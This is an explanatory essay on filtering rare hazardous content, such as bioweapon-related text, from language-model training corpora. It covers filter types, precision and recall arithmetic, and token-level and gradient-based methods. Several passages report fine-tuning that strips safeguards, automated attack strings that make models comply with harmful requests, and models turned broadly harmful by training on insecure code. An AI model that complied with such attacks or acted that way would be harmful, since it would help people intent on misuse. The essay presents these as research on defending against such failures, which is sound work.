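# Filtering rare hazardous content from training corpora: recall against the amount of data reviewed and removed

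## What filtering a training corpus for rare hazards involves

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a large language model acquires most of its knowledge. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training software adjusts it to make the right continuation more likely. Most of the text comes from the open web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose developers published all of its training data. They began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after cleaning the collection and removing duplicates. The main web portion of the corpus in *K2-V2* (2025) holds about 6.4 billion documents, averaging 544 words each. One person spending a minute on each document, day and night, would need about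 12,000 years to review them all.

Programs, rather than people, select the documents a model learns from. Most of this filtering removes spam, fragments, repetition and text in the wrong language. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, these routine steps alone discarded about 85% of the documents. Developers use the same tools to try to find and remove documents that would teach the model something hazardous, such as how to make a biological weapon.

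In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue for filtering data before training because methods for making a trained model forget often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage useful abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that such training can undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, whereas their models, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps on biothreat-related text. These models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does not stop a model from using information it can look up.

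Much of the relevant text is also dual-use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate science and misuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that accurate classifiers are hard to build for such material, but argues that filtering is still the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

### Address lists, word lists and classifiers

Most harm filters are one of three kinds, which *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes along with their known faults. The kind that takes the least computation is a list of web addresses, which removes every document from a listed address without checking its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used a list of about 4.6 million addresses, most of them adult sites. In a test on 832 million pages, the list matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. Fewer than a hundred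 wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites, made up a significant portion of the matches. The developers found them only by inspecting by hand every address with more than 4,000 hits. One wrong entry can therefore remove thousands of pages. For rare hazards, it is worse that the filter misses dangerous documents on otherwise ordinary sites.

A word list matches words regardless of their meaning. The best-known case is C4, a web corpus whose developers dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), that list was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Arnett and colleagues found many instances of one listed insult in a collection of historical newspapers, and it always referred to an animal. Developers can soften the rule by trimming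 the list or requiring more than one match, but they then miss more of the content they want to remove. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) reports that its developers kept their list of 36,289 words conservative to avoid deleting too much, and added classifiers to catch what the list missed.

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous text from harmless text. It can be little more than a weighted count of words, or it can be a language model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that a widely used toxicity classifier is far more accurate than rules, though it labels some neutral text as toxic. Classifiers also perform poorly on text unlike their training examples. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier on old scanned documents, it tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and was overly sensitive to words such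 as "army". All three kinds of filter work only where a document's content, or at least its address, reveals the problem, a limit that *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) points out for classifiers in particular.

Developers combine the three methods in different ways. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) combines address filtering with a classifier for sensitive content, while *AICC* (2025) relies on address and keyword lists for safety. Outsiders often cannot judge how well these filters work. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful content. Most of the published experience concerns pornography and abusive language, which are common on the web. Weapons-related text is much rarer, which changes the tradeoff between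 recall and the amount of data reviewed and removed.

### The terms, and one worked example

This example uses an invented corpus of 400 million documents. A document is *hazardous* if it meets the written definition of what the filter should remove. *Prevalence* is the share of documents that are hazardous. Here it is 0.1%, so 400,000 documents are hazardous and 399.6 million are harmless.

The classifier gives every document a *score*, and a higher score means that the document is more likely to be hazardous. The developer picks a *threshold*, the score above which the filter flags a document, either to remove it or to send it on for further review. Three rates then describe the result:

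- *Recall* is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter catches.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous.

A classifier can have high precision but low recall. Ettinger and colleagues tested their topic classifier on 20,000 held-out documents. For adult content, its precision was 0.894 and its recall 0.575, so nearly nine in ten of the documents it put in that category belonged there, but it missed more than four in ten of those it should have found. A developer who checked only the flagged documents would have overestimated how well the classifier worked, because the missed documents were not among them.

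Suppose the filter for the invented corpus has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the developer deletes everything it flags. The developer would then delete 380,000 of the 400,000 hazardous documents, along with 19.98 million of the 399.6 million harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 380,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980,000 | 379,620,000 | 399,600,000 |
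| All documents | 20,360,000 | 379,640,000 | 400,000,000 |

The *removed share* is the share of the whole corpus that the filter takes out, in this case 20.36 million documents, or 5.09%. The calculation works for any filter that deletes what it flags:

removed share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

With the numbers of the example, 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.04995 = 0.0509.

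Of the 20.36 million documents the filter removes, 380,000 are hazardous, which is a precision of 1.9%. The filter removes about 53 harmless documents for every hazardous one, and still leaves 20,000 hazardous documents in the training data.

That precision is low mainly because hazardous documents are rare in the corpus. On a test set in which half the documents are hazardous, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 95%. Changing the proportions of hazardous and harmless documents changes precision, but does not by itself alter recall or the false-positive rate, because each of those is calculated within one group. Precision on a balanced test set therefore doesn't predict precision on a corpus where only one document in a thousand is hazardous.

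Almost all of the removed share comes from false positives, because hazardous documents can add at most 0.1% of the corpus to it. If recall rose from 95% to 100% and nothing else changed, the removed share would go from 5.09% to 5.095%. If instead the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, the removed share would drop to 2.59%. For at least half of the removed documents to be hazardous, the filter could flag no more than about one in 1,050 harmless documents.

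With a given classifier, a developer normally raises recall by lowering the threshold, which also flags more harmless documents. These extra harmless documents can double the share of the corpus that is removed, while the extra hazardous ones barely change it.

Accuracy, the share of all documents that a filter sorts correctly, is useless for judging these filters. The filter in the example sorts 380 million of 400 million documents correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. A filter that removes nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it sorts every harmless document correctly, even though it misses every hazardous one.

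### Reviewing text and losing it

A filter's two kinds of error have different effects. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, notes that missed documents remain available for the model to learn from, while false positives remove useful text. The table above omits the *review load*, the share of the corpus that a compute-intensive classifier or a person has to examine. Discussions of a filter's *throughput*, the amount of data processed for a given review effort, tend to conflate the review load with the loss of harmless text from training.

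The share of the corpus that the filter flags equals the share removed from training only when the developer deletes every flagged document unread. Suppose instead that people read all 20.36 million flagged documents and make no mistakes. They review 5.09% of the corpus but remove only the 380,000 hazardous documents, or 0.095%. At a minute per document, the reading takes about 339,000 hours, or some 170 working years. It keeps the harmless flagged documents in the corpus, but recall is 95% under either policy because nobody looks at the 20,000 hazardous documents that the filter never flagged.

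In real pipelines, the processing time a filter takes can differ greatly from the share of data it removes. Ettinger and colleagues timed each step in the first cleaning of their web data. Filters on document length removed 40% of the pool and took 8% of the processing time, while quality classifiers took almost 25% of the time and removed nothing at that stage. The whole cleaning cost about $11,300 for 252.6 billion documents, or less than five cents per million, which is why developers can afford to run simple rules over everything. Chen and colleagues, however, judged their most accurate classifier too expensive to run on a full corpus. *FLUX* (2026), which deals with ordinary quality filtering, also treats the amount of computing and the amount of text retained as separate priorities.

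Routine cleaning discards far more than 5% of the raw web, so the volume of text lost to filtering may matter little. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one, and any developer with text to spare can do the same. But false positives are the harmless documents that most resemble hazardous ones. For a filter aimed at weapons, these include a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry, the subjects in which Chen and colleagues saw the main damage from filtering too aggressively. We can't tell from a removed share of 5.09% alone whether the loss is trivial and spread thinly over the whole web, or a large part of what the model would have learned about microbiology.

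The worked example also assumed its most important numbers. A real developer does not initially know that recall is 95% or that prevalence is 0.1%, and nobody has looked at the documents the filter missed. Before trusting such a filter, the developer has to work out how much text it must review and lose to reach a given level of recall, and how to estimate that recall. The developer also has to decide how much recall is enough, which depends on what a model can learn from the 20,000 hazardous documents still in its training data.

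## Deciding what counts as hazardous and how large a piece of text to remove

A filter's recall depends on the definition of a hazardous document as much as on the classifier, so a reported recall of 95% means little unless we know what the labellers counted as hazardous. The filter in the invented corpus misses 20,000 of 400,000 hazardous documents, which is a recall of 95%. Suppose the developer later decides that only 40,000 of the 400,000 would give real help to someone building a weapon. The same filter's recall under this narrower definition could be anywhere from 50%, if all 20,000 missed documents are among the 40,000, to 100%, if none are.

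### Topic, usefulness and measured effect

A definition based on topic is the easiest to apply, because a labeller only has to recognise the subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filtering out broad categories such as sexual content and leaving detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. But a filter for the topic of weapons would also remove news reports, history and arms-control policy, which are of little use to anyone planning an attack. It would also miss papers on general laboratory methods that never mention a weapon but might help someone make one.

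Under a definition by usefulness, a document is instead hazardous if it would help a person who intends harm. This is closer to what the developer cares about but much harder to label. Whether a document would help depends on who that person is, since a step that any trained biologist knows may be what a novice lacks. It can also depend on what else the person has read. Labelling therefore takes specialists, who will sometimes disagree. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to draw a precise line, and they warn that such attempts usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

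Neil Rathi and Alec Radford combined the two approaches when they filtered medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, to cover information that could be useful in a clinic, and left out health policy, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. Another team could reasonably have counted psychiatry as medical, and its filter would then have had a different recall on the same corpus. Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the subjects of the medical exams they used to test their models.

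Both kinds of definition concern what a document contains. A developer could instead define a hazardous document by its effect on a model trained on it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this effect is the real target and that their classifier only approximates it, because some medical text teaches the model little and some text without medical content may still improve its medical ability.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter of this kind on fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of examples that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The filter is meant to preserve the model's safety behaviour rather than remove hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on examples that look innocent can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the filter uses gradients to look for the examples responsible. An example's gradient describes how training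 on it would change the model's parameters, so two examples with very different wording can have similar gradients.

In one study, researchers started with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and took 43,469 unsafe responses from another public dataset as examples of harmful content. They used a small language model to compute a compressed gradient for every example in both sets, then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses. For comparison, they had a larger language model rate the content of each example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and removed the worst-scoring 20%. They also trained comparison models on the whole dataset and on what remained after removing a random 20%.

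The researchers fine-tuned three models of one to two billion parameters on each version of the dataset, repeating each run three times. They then attacked the models with an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. On the Qwen model, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on the full dataset, 47.3% after filtering by the judge and 37.0% after filtering by gradient, a relative fall of about 22% from the full dataset. In the same order, success rates were 38.0%, 39.0% and 30.3% on Llama, and 48.3%, 46.3% and 41.3% on Olmo. The gradient filter also did better than the judge on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and against a second attack that spreads the request over a conversation. Scores on general ability, mathematics and programming mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models.

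The two filters took their 20% from different places:

| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient | Removed by judge |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| OpenMath GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Persona maths (mathematics) | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| WildJailbreak (attempts to get round safeguards) | 39.4% | 32.8% |

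Reddy and colleagues take the judge's nearly identical removal rates on the mathematics sets as a sign that it responds only to surface content, while gradients pick up real differences between similar-looking examples. Random tie-breaking could also explain the similar rates, because the judge gave whole-number scores and ties were broken at random. If the judge gave almost all the mathematics and programming examples the same harmless score, a random draw among the ties could have produced their removal rate of about 15.5%. In that case, only about 5% of the dataset scored as more harmful, and tied examples chosen at random filled the rest of the 20% budget.

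The comparison at 20% therefore puts the judge at a disadvantage. Across the budgets tested on the smaller Llama model, the judge did best at 10% removal, with an attack success rate of 35.0%, against 33.7% for the gradient filter at the same budget. That gap is within the variation between training runs. The gradient filter kept improving up to 20%, which suggests that it had found more of the data responsible for the attacks' success. At 40% removal, both filters left the model easier to attack than no filtering did.

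The study's computing requirements are encouraging for anyone filtering a pretraining corpus. Computing the gradients for the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that rate, the 400 million documents of the invented corpus would need roughly 3,500 processor-hours if they were of similar length. But the study did not test whether gradients can find documents that teach hazardous facts. Defining hazardous text by its effect also requires someone to choose examples of harm, and the study tried only one set, of 43,469 unsafe responses.

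The gradient method also needs a suitable model. A separate experiment used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, and tested whether gradients linked that code to the harmful answers. With a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. For this more indirect kind of harm, the signal was clear only in a model that had already learned the harmful behavior, which is a problem for a developer who wants to filter before training.

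### Filtering a stand-in

Published experiments on filtering hazardous knowledge mostly target a safer proxy for it. O'Brien and colleagues targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote to cover subjects close to biological weapons while remaining harmless. The team built its word list from the 24,453 documents that accompany the benchmark, which include many biology papers. Rathi and Radford chose a more distant proxy, removing medicine while trying to keep biology.

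Such proxies let researchers publish their methods and results without giving anyone a guide to the dangerous material. They also let researchers measure success on models small enough for them to train. Rathi and Radford explain that they could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, whereas small models do learn some medicine. Their models with 1.8 billion parameters still did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a collection of educational pages.

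The proxies also resemble the real target in that both are precise knowledge, which probably matters. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments on toxic text, in which filtering sometimes left models easier to attack. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They present this as speculation, but if they are right, filtering would also work for weapons-related biology.

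The proxies, however, are far more common than the hazards they represent. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of their corpus as medical. The filter in the invented corpus has a precision of 1.9%, but its precision would be about 81% if 18% of documents were hazardous. A classifier can therefore do little damage to neighbouring subjects in an experiment on medical text, yet discard mostly harmless text when its target is rare.

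Rarity also makes the classifier harder to build. Rathi and Radford could assemble training data in which half the text was medical, but a developer with a narrow weapons-related target may struggle to find enough real examples and may not want to show them to many labellers. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and questions, even though these cover deliberately harmless material.

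The measure of success, WMDP-Bio, is also a proxy. A model that fails it lacks the facts in its questions, but O'Brien and colleagues state that the benchmark does not directly measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may require skills such as using tools or interpreting images. Their experiments therefore do not test whether a filter can find a much rarer target, or whether removing that target would take away the ability that the developer fears.

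### Long documents and the any-chunk rule

After defining hazardous content, the developer has to decide what unit of text to apply the definition to. Many classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so developers split long documents into chunks and combine the chunks' scores. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a method for selecting educational web pages, splits each document into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and averages their scores.

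Averaging chunk scores across a document works poorly for rare hazards, because the dangerous part may fill a single page. If one chunk in twenty scores 0.95 and the others score 0.05, the average is 0.095 and the document looks harmless. Averaging works better for educational value, which tends to run through a whole document.

A developer who is worried about missing that page can instead remove a document if any one of its chunks scores above the threshold. This rule catches the document in the example, but gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake on a long document than on a short one. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and that its errors are independent of each other. The probability of wrongly removing a harmless document with *n* chunks is then:

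1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, its errors are independent, and a document is flagged if any of its chunks is. A harmless document of one chunk then has a 1% chance of being flagged. The chance rises to 18% for 20 chunks, about the length of a research paper, and 63% for 100 chunks, the length of a short book. To keep the error at 1% for documents of 20 chunks, the developer would need a classifier that wrongly flags only about one harmless chunk in 2,000. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would also lower recall, including on short documents, where the error rate was already low.

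Errors in real documents are not independent, because the chunks of one document share a subject and a style. This clustering means that the rule removes fewer than 18% of harmless 20-chunk documents at the same average error rate. The losses fall more heavily on documents such as microbiology textbooks, which might contain dozens of chunks that each slightly resemble the hazard, than on long novels, which contain none. A model is also likely to learn much of its science from papers and textbooks, so a developer who uses this rule should measure the false-positive rate separately by document length and subject.

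Adjusting the any-chunk rule for document length would let through long documents that contain a short hazardous passage, which the rule is meant to catch. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for mobile devices, makes this kind of adjustment for profanity. It removes a document only if the ratio of profane terms exceeds 0.005, so that a whole text is not lost over an isolated swear word. This works because a few swear words in a long book do little harm, whereas a page of working instructions is just as dangerous in a long book as on its own.

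The developer can also remove only the flagged chunk and keep the rest. In the example with 20 chunks, this reduces the loss of harmless text from 18% to 1%, with the same classifier and threshold. Developers already treat personal data this way. The Beam model's developers, for example, scrubbed sensitive details out of their corpus.

Removing only the flagged chunks, rather than the whole document, lowers recall. If a document has two hazardous chunks and a classifier has an independent 80% chance of catching each, a filter that removes the whole document after any flag will remove both chunks 96% of the time. A filter that removes only the flagged chunks will leave 20% of the hazardous chunks in the corpus on average. Whole-document removal catches some of the chunks the classifier misses because hazardous passages tend to occur near each other.

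### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford compared removing single tokens with removing whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical by the token-level measure. Document filtering therefore removed about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it missed medical passages in documents classified as non-medical.

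To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed a label for each token, which would be very slow to produce by hand. They got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as health information. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for a model with nine billion parameters. They used one language model to describe each feature in words and another to identify which descriptions were medical. After they discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

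A token counted as medical if at least two medical features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active. This second step was meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just the technical word.

Running a model of that size over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier combines two language models, one that processes text from left to right and one that processes it from right to left. Both directions matter because a word such as "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words that show which is meant may come before or after it. The final version has 224 million parameters and scored 0.894 on test documents by F1, which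 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A larger general-purpose model, with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812.

The document classifier was the worse filter despite its higher F1 of 0.941. That score measures how well it sorts whole documents, so it doesn't count harmless text removed with a medical document or medical paragraphs left in a harmless one. Recall can be compared between filters only if it is calculated over the same unit of text.

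Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. With masking, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original token. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data, and trained others on the unfiltered data and on data filtered by document.

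To compare the units at equal strength, they varied the threshold so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered corpus. The aim was to raise the model's prediction error on medical papers without raising it on biology papers. At the same error on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower error on biology papers. They tested this range of thresholds at only one model size.

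The effect of filtering was measured across model sizes as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more computing a filtered model uses than an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

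The larger number deserves some caution because it probably depends on extending a trend beyond the measured range. Under the usual rule for dividing computing between model size and data, an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing would have around 20 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in the main comparison. Prediction error also favours methods that directly prevent training on the predictions being measured, as the paper notes for masking.

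They therefore tested the largest models in other ways. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered scores further than document filtering on one of those exams and on a broader medical test. Results on the subjects to be kept were equivalent, although token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology. When they fine-tuned the models on medical text to restore the missing knowledge, they needed between eight and nine times as much text to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering.

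Token removal also made the models easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary questions. After the same training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering smaller units of text works better when hazardous and harmless text share a document. Suppose a 10,000-token document contains a 500-token hazardous passage. A document filter must either remove the whole document, including 9,500 harmless tokens, or keep it all, including the hazardous passage. A perfect token filter removes only the 500 hazardous tokens, so it achieves the same recall as removing the document without losing any harmless text.

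When a hazard is rare, nearly everything the filter removes is a false positive, so keeping the harmless parts of hazardous documents saves little. In the invented corpus, even if half the text in every removed hazardous document were harmless, keeping it would save the equivalent of only 190,000 documents, about 1% of the loss. A finer unit could save much more by making each false positive smaller, so that a mistake removes a sentence instead of a whole paper. Whether it does depends on how much harmless text the token classifier flags in total. Medicine is too common in Rathi and Radford's corpus for their results to settle this for a target as rare as 0.1%.

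Finer labels are also harder to get, and an autoencoder may have no suitable features for a narrow or difficult subject. Rathi and Radford partly solved this by giving every token the label of its sentence or document and training a token classifier on those coarse labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than filters trained on finer labels, though the gap widened as models grew. Random errors in the labels reduced performance more than coarse labels did.

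Finally, removing words leaves gaps, so the model trains on broken sentences. Masking keeps the sentences whole, but the model still processes the medical words as context for predicting the harmless ones, and may learn something about their meaning.

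## How the spread of hazard and of scores sets the trade-off

For a given definition of hazard and unit of text, the share of the corpus a developer must review or remove to reach a given recall depends on how unevenly the hazard is spread across documents and how closely the classifier's scores track it. If a few documents hold most of the hazard and the classifier ranks them first, the developer may catch half of it by reviewing or removing less than 1% of the corpus, but may still have to go through nearly all of the corpus to catch 99%.

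### Recall against the share reviewed

A document's *expected hazard* is the probability that it is hazardous multiplied by how harmful it would be if it were. A document with a 2% chance of being hazardous and a harm of 100 on some scale has an expected hazard of 2. One with a 60% chance and a harm of 1 has an expected hazard of 0.6, so the first document is the better one to review, even though it is less likely to be hazardous.

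A developer can review the documents with the highest expected hazard first. If *q* is the share of the corpus reviewed so far and *R(q)* is the share of the total expected hazard caught, the curve of R(q) against q climbs from zero to 100%. Reviewing in random order would give a straight diagonal, because each 10% of the corpus reviewed would hold about 10% of the hazard. If the developer deletes documents unread instead of reviewing them, q is the share removed and the curve is the same.

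The slope of the curve at any point is

R′(q) = expected hazard of the document at position q ÷ average expected hazard in the corpus

The slope is the marginal yield relative to reading at random. Where the slope is 20, the next document holds on average 20 times as much hazard as a randomly chosen one. If all hazardous documents are equally harmful, multiplying the slope by the prevalence gives the chance that the next document is hazardous. In the invented corpus, where the prevalence is 0.1%, a slope of 20 means one hazardous document in every fifty reviewed. Because the documents are sorted, the slope never rises, so each further point of recall requires at least as much review as the point before it.

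For the same amount of review, no other order catches more expected hazard than reviewing documents from highest expected hazard to lowest. Any other set of the same size includes some document A and leaves out a higher-ranked document B, which has at least as much expected hazard. Replacing A with B never lowers the expected total caught, and repeating such swaps leads to the set chosen by the sorted order.

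The argument depends on every document taking the same time to review. If a book takes a hundred times as long as a web page, the developer should sort by expected hazard per minute of reading. The argument also depends on the scores putting documents in the right order, but the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Halving every score, for example, would not change the order.

The curve therefore depends on both the classifier and the corpus. A perfect classifier would rank all 400,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus first and reach full recall after 0.1% of the corpus, while one that ranked documents at random would produce the diagonal. The filter from the worked example gives one point on its curve, 95% recall at 5.09% of the corpus, which is about 19 times the recall expected from reading the same number of documents at random. The developer can't tell from that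 one point how much of the corpus they would have to review to find the first half of the hazardous documents, or how much more to find the last 5%.

### A heavy tail and the last percent

Two simple distributions show how much the shape can vary. Economists use the Pareto distribution to describe wealth, where a few people own much of the total. Applied to documents, the share with an expected hazard above some value *x* is (m/x)^α. Here *m* is the lowest expected hazard that any document has, and α, the tail index, sets how quickly large values become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The document at position q then has an expected hazard of m × q^(−1/α). Adding these values up from the top and dividing by the total gives

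R(q) = q^(1 − 1/α)

With a tail index of 1.16, the exponent is 0.138 and the most hazardous 20% of documents hold 80% of the hazard, which matches the 80/20 rule.

For comparison, suppose that expected hazard takes every value between zero and some maximum equally often. The document at position q then has an expected hazard proportional to 1 − q, which gives

R(q) = 1 − (1 − q)²

| Share of hazard caught | Corpus reviewed, Pareto (tail index 1.16) | Corpus reviewed, uniform from zero |
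|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 55% |
| 90% | 47% | 68% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% |

In a corpus of 400 million documents, catching half the hazard requires flagging 2.6 million documents under the Pareto distribution and 117 million under the uniform one. Catching 99% requires flagging 372 million and 360 million, respectively. The heavy tail therefore reduces the number of documents flagged to catch half the hazard by a factor of more than forty, but makes little difference at 99%.

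This happens because a Pareto distribution has a lowest value above zero, and with a tail index of 1.16 the average is only 7.25 times that value. Even the lowest-ranked document therefore has 14% of the average hazard, and the last 7% of the corpus still holds 1% of the total. A Pareto distribution describes the web poorly, because most web pages are recipes, match reports, product listings and the like, which contain nothing that would help someone make a weapon.

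If instead only 1% of documents carry any hazard, with the same Pareto spread among them, every review share in the Pareto column shrinks a hundredfold, and 99% recall requires reviewing 0.93% of the corpus. The tail is as heavy as before, but the last percent no longer requires an extreme amount of review.

However, a classifier can rarely rule out hazard completely. Suppose the remaining 99% of documents contain 2% of the hazard, spread so evenly that the scores don't help locate it. Reaching 98% recall still requires reviewing 1% of the corpus, but reaching 99% now requires reviewing 50.5%, because the developer has to read half of the remaining documents to find half of the hazard in them. In the invented corpus, that 2% would be 8,000 hazardous documents among 396 million, or one in 49,500. A developer who samples a few thousand low-scoring documents will probably see none of them.

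High recall can therefore require reviewing and removing little data or a very large amount, depending on how much hazardous content remains among the lowest-scoring documents. A steep start to the recall curve is not evidence of how much remains there.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Another common model assumes that the scores of harmless documents form a bell curve, and that those of hazardous documents form a second one with the same width and a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width), indicates how well the classifier separates the two groups.

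Take a distance of three standard deviations. To catch 95% of hazardous documents, the threshold must sit 1.645 standard deviations below their average. That is 1.355 above the harmless average, and about 9% of harmless documents score higher than that. The same steps give the other rows of this table for the invented corpus:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Chance that a document right at the threshold is hazardous |
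|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13% | 0.5 million | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 9% | 35 million | 1 in 1,500 |
| 99% | 25% | 100 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| 99.9% | 54% | 214 million | 1 in 118,000 |

The last column shows the marginal yield. Raising recall from 95% to 99% catches 16,000 more hazardous documents and flags 65 million more harmless ones, about 4,000 for each additional hazardous document caught. Raising it to 99.9% catches another 3,600 and flags about 32,000 more harmless documents for each. At 99.9% recall, the filter flags more than half of the corpus.

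A better classifier helps most when the target recall is high. Moving the average scores from three to four standard deviations apart would cut the false-positive rate at 99% recall from 25% to just under 5%. The worked example's filter, with 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 5%, fits a distance of 3.29 standard deviations, at which 99% recall would bring a false-positive rate of about 17%.

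Assuming that scores follow a bell curve makes a filter look better than it is, because the curve puts very few hazardous documents far below the average, while real classifiers have blind spots. O'Brien and colleagues note that their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, and that a classifier trained on these might struggle with the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news story or an exam. They had a language model rewrite papers in those forms to widen the training set. The examples were still only in English, which the team suggests may have led the classifier to wrongly flag translation exercises. Hazardous text in another language could just as easily score too low.

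Suppose that the classifier doesn't recognise 2% of hazardous documents and scores them just like harmless text. With the other 98% still three standard deviations away from harmless text, the false-positive rate at 99% recall rises from 25% to about 55%. The thinly spread 2% in the previous model had the same effect. Lowering the threshold is an ineffective way to find such documents, and a developer would do better to collect examples of them and retrain the classifier.

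### High scores and high hazard

The term "heavy tail" can mean that a few documents get very high scores, that a few documents would cause most of the harm, or that a few sources contain most of the hazardous documents. Any of these can be true without the others, and each requires a different response.

The distribution of raw scores matters least, because the curve of recall against the amount reviewed depends only on how the scores rank the documents. Squaring every score between 0 and 1, or taking its logarithm, changes the shape of the distribution but not the ranking. A long tail of high scores may simply reflect how the classifier was built.

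The distribution of scores affects how much text a given threshold removes. For *Dolma*, an early open corpus of three trillion tokens of English text, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers on a public set of toxic comments, one to detect hate and the other to detect content unsuitable for work. They removed every web sentence that scored above a threshold. Most scores lay near 0 or near 1. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%.

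A thousandfold cut in the threshold removed about five times as much text. Roughly a quarter of the text had scores between the two thresholds. Since few scores lay in the middle of the range, most of that quarter was probably close to zero, where a tiny change in the threshold can greatly change how much text is removed. Two well-separated peaks show only that the classifier rarely gives an intermediate score, not that its scores are correct. The toxic sentences it missed would be in the peak near zero, along with the harmless ones.

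Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on ordinary benchmarks, but Soldaini and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target size. To their surprise, the filters for quality, toxicity and duplication removed mostly different text, so the losses added up. The benchmark results don't show that the extra quarter removed by the stricter filter was toxic, because the tests measured general ability and the filter may have removed a lot of badly written text.

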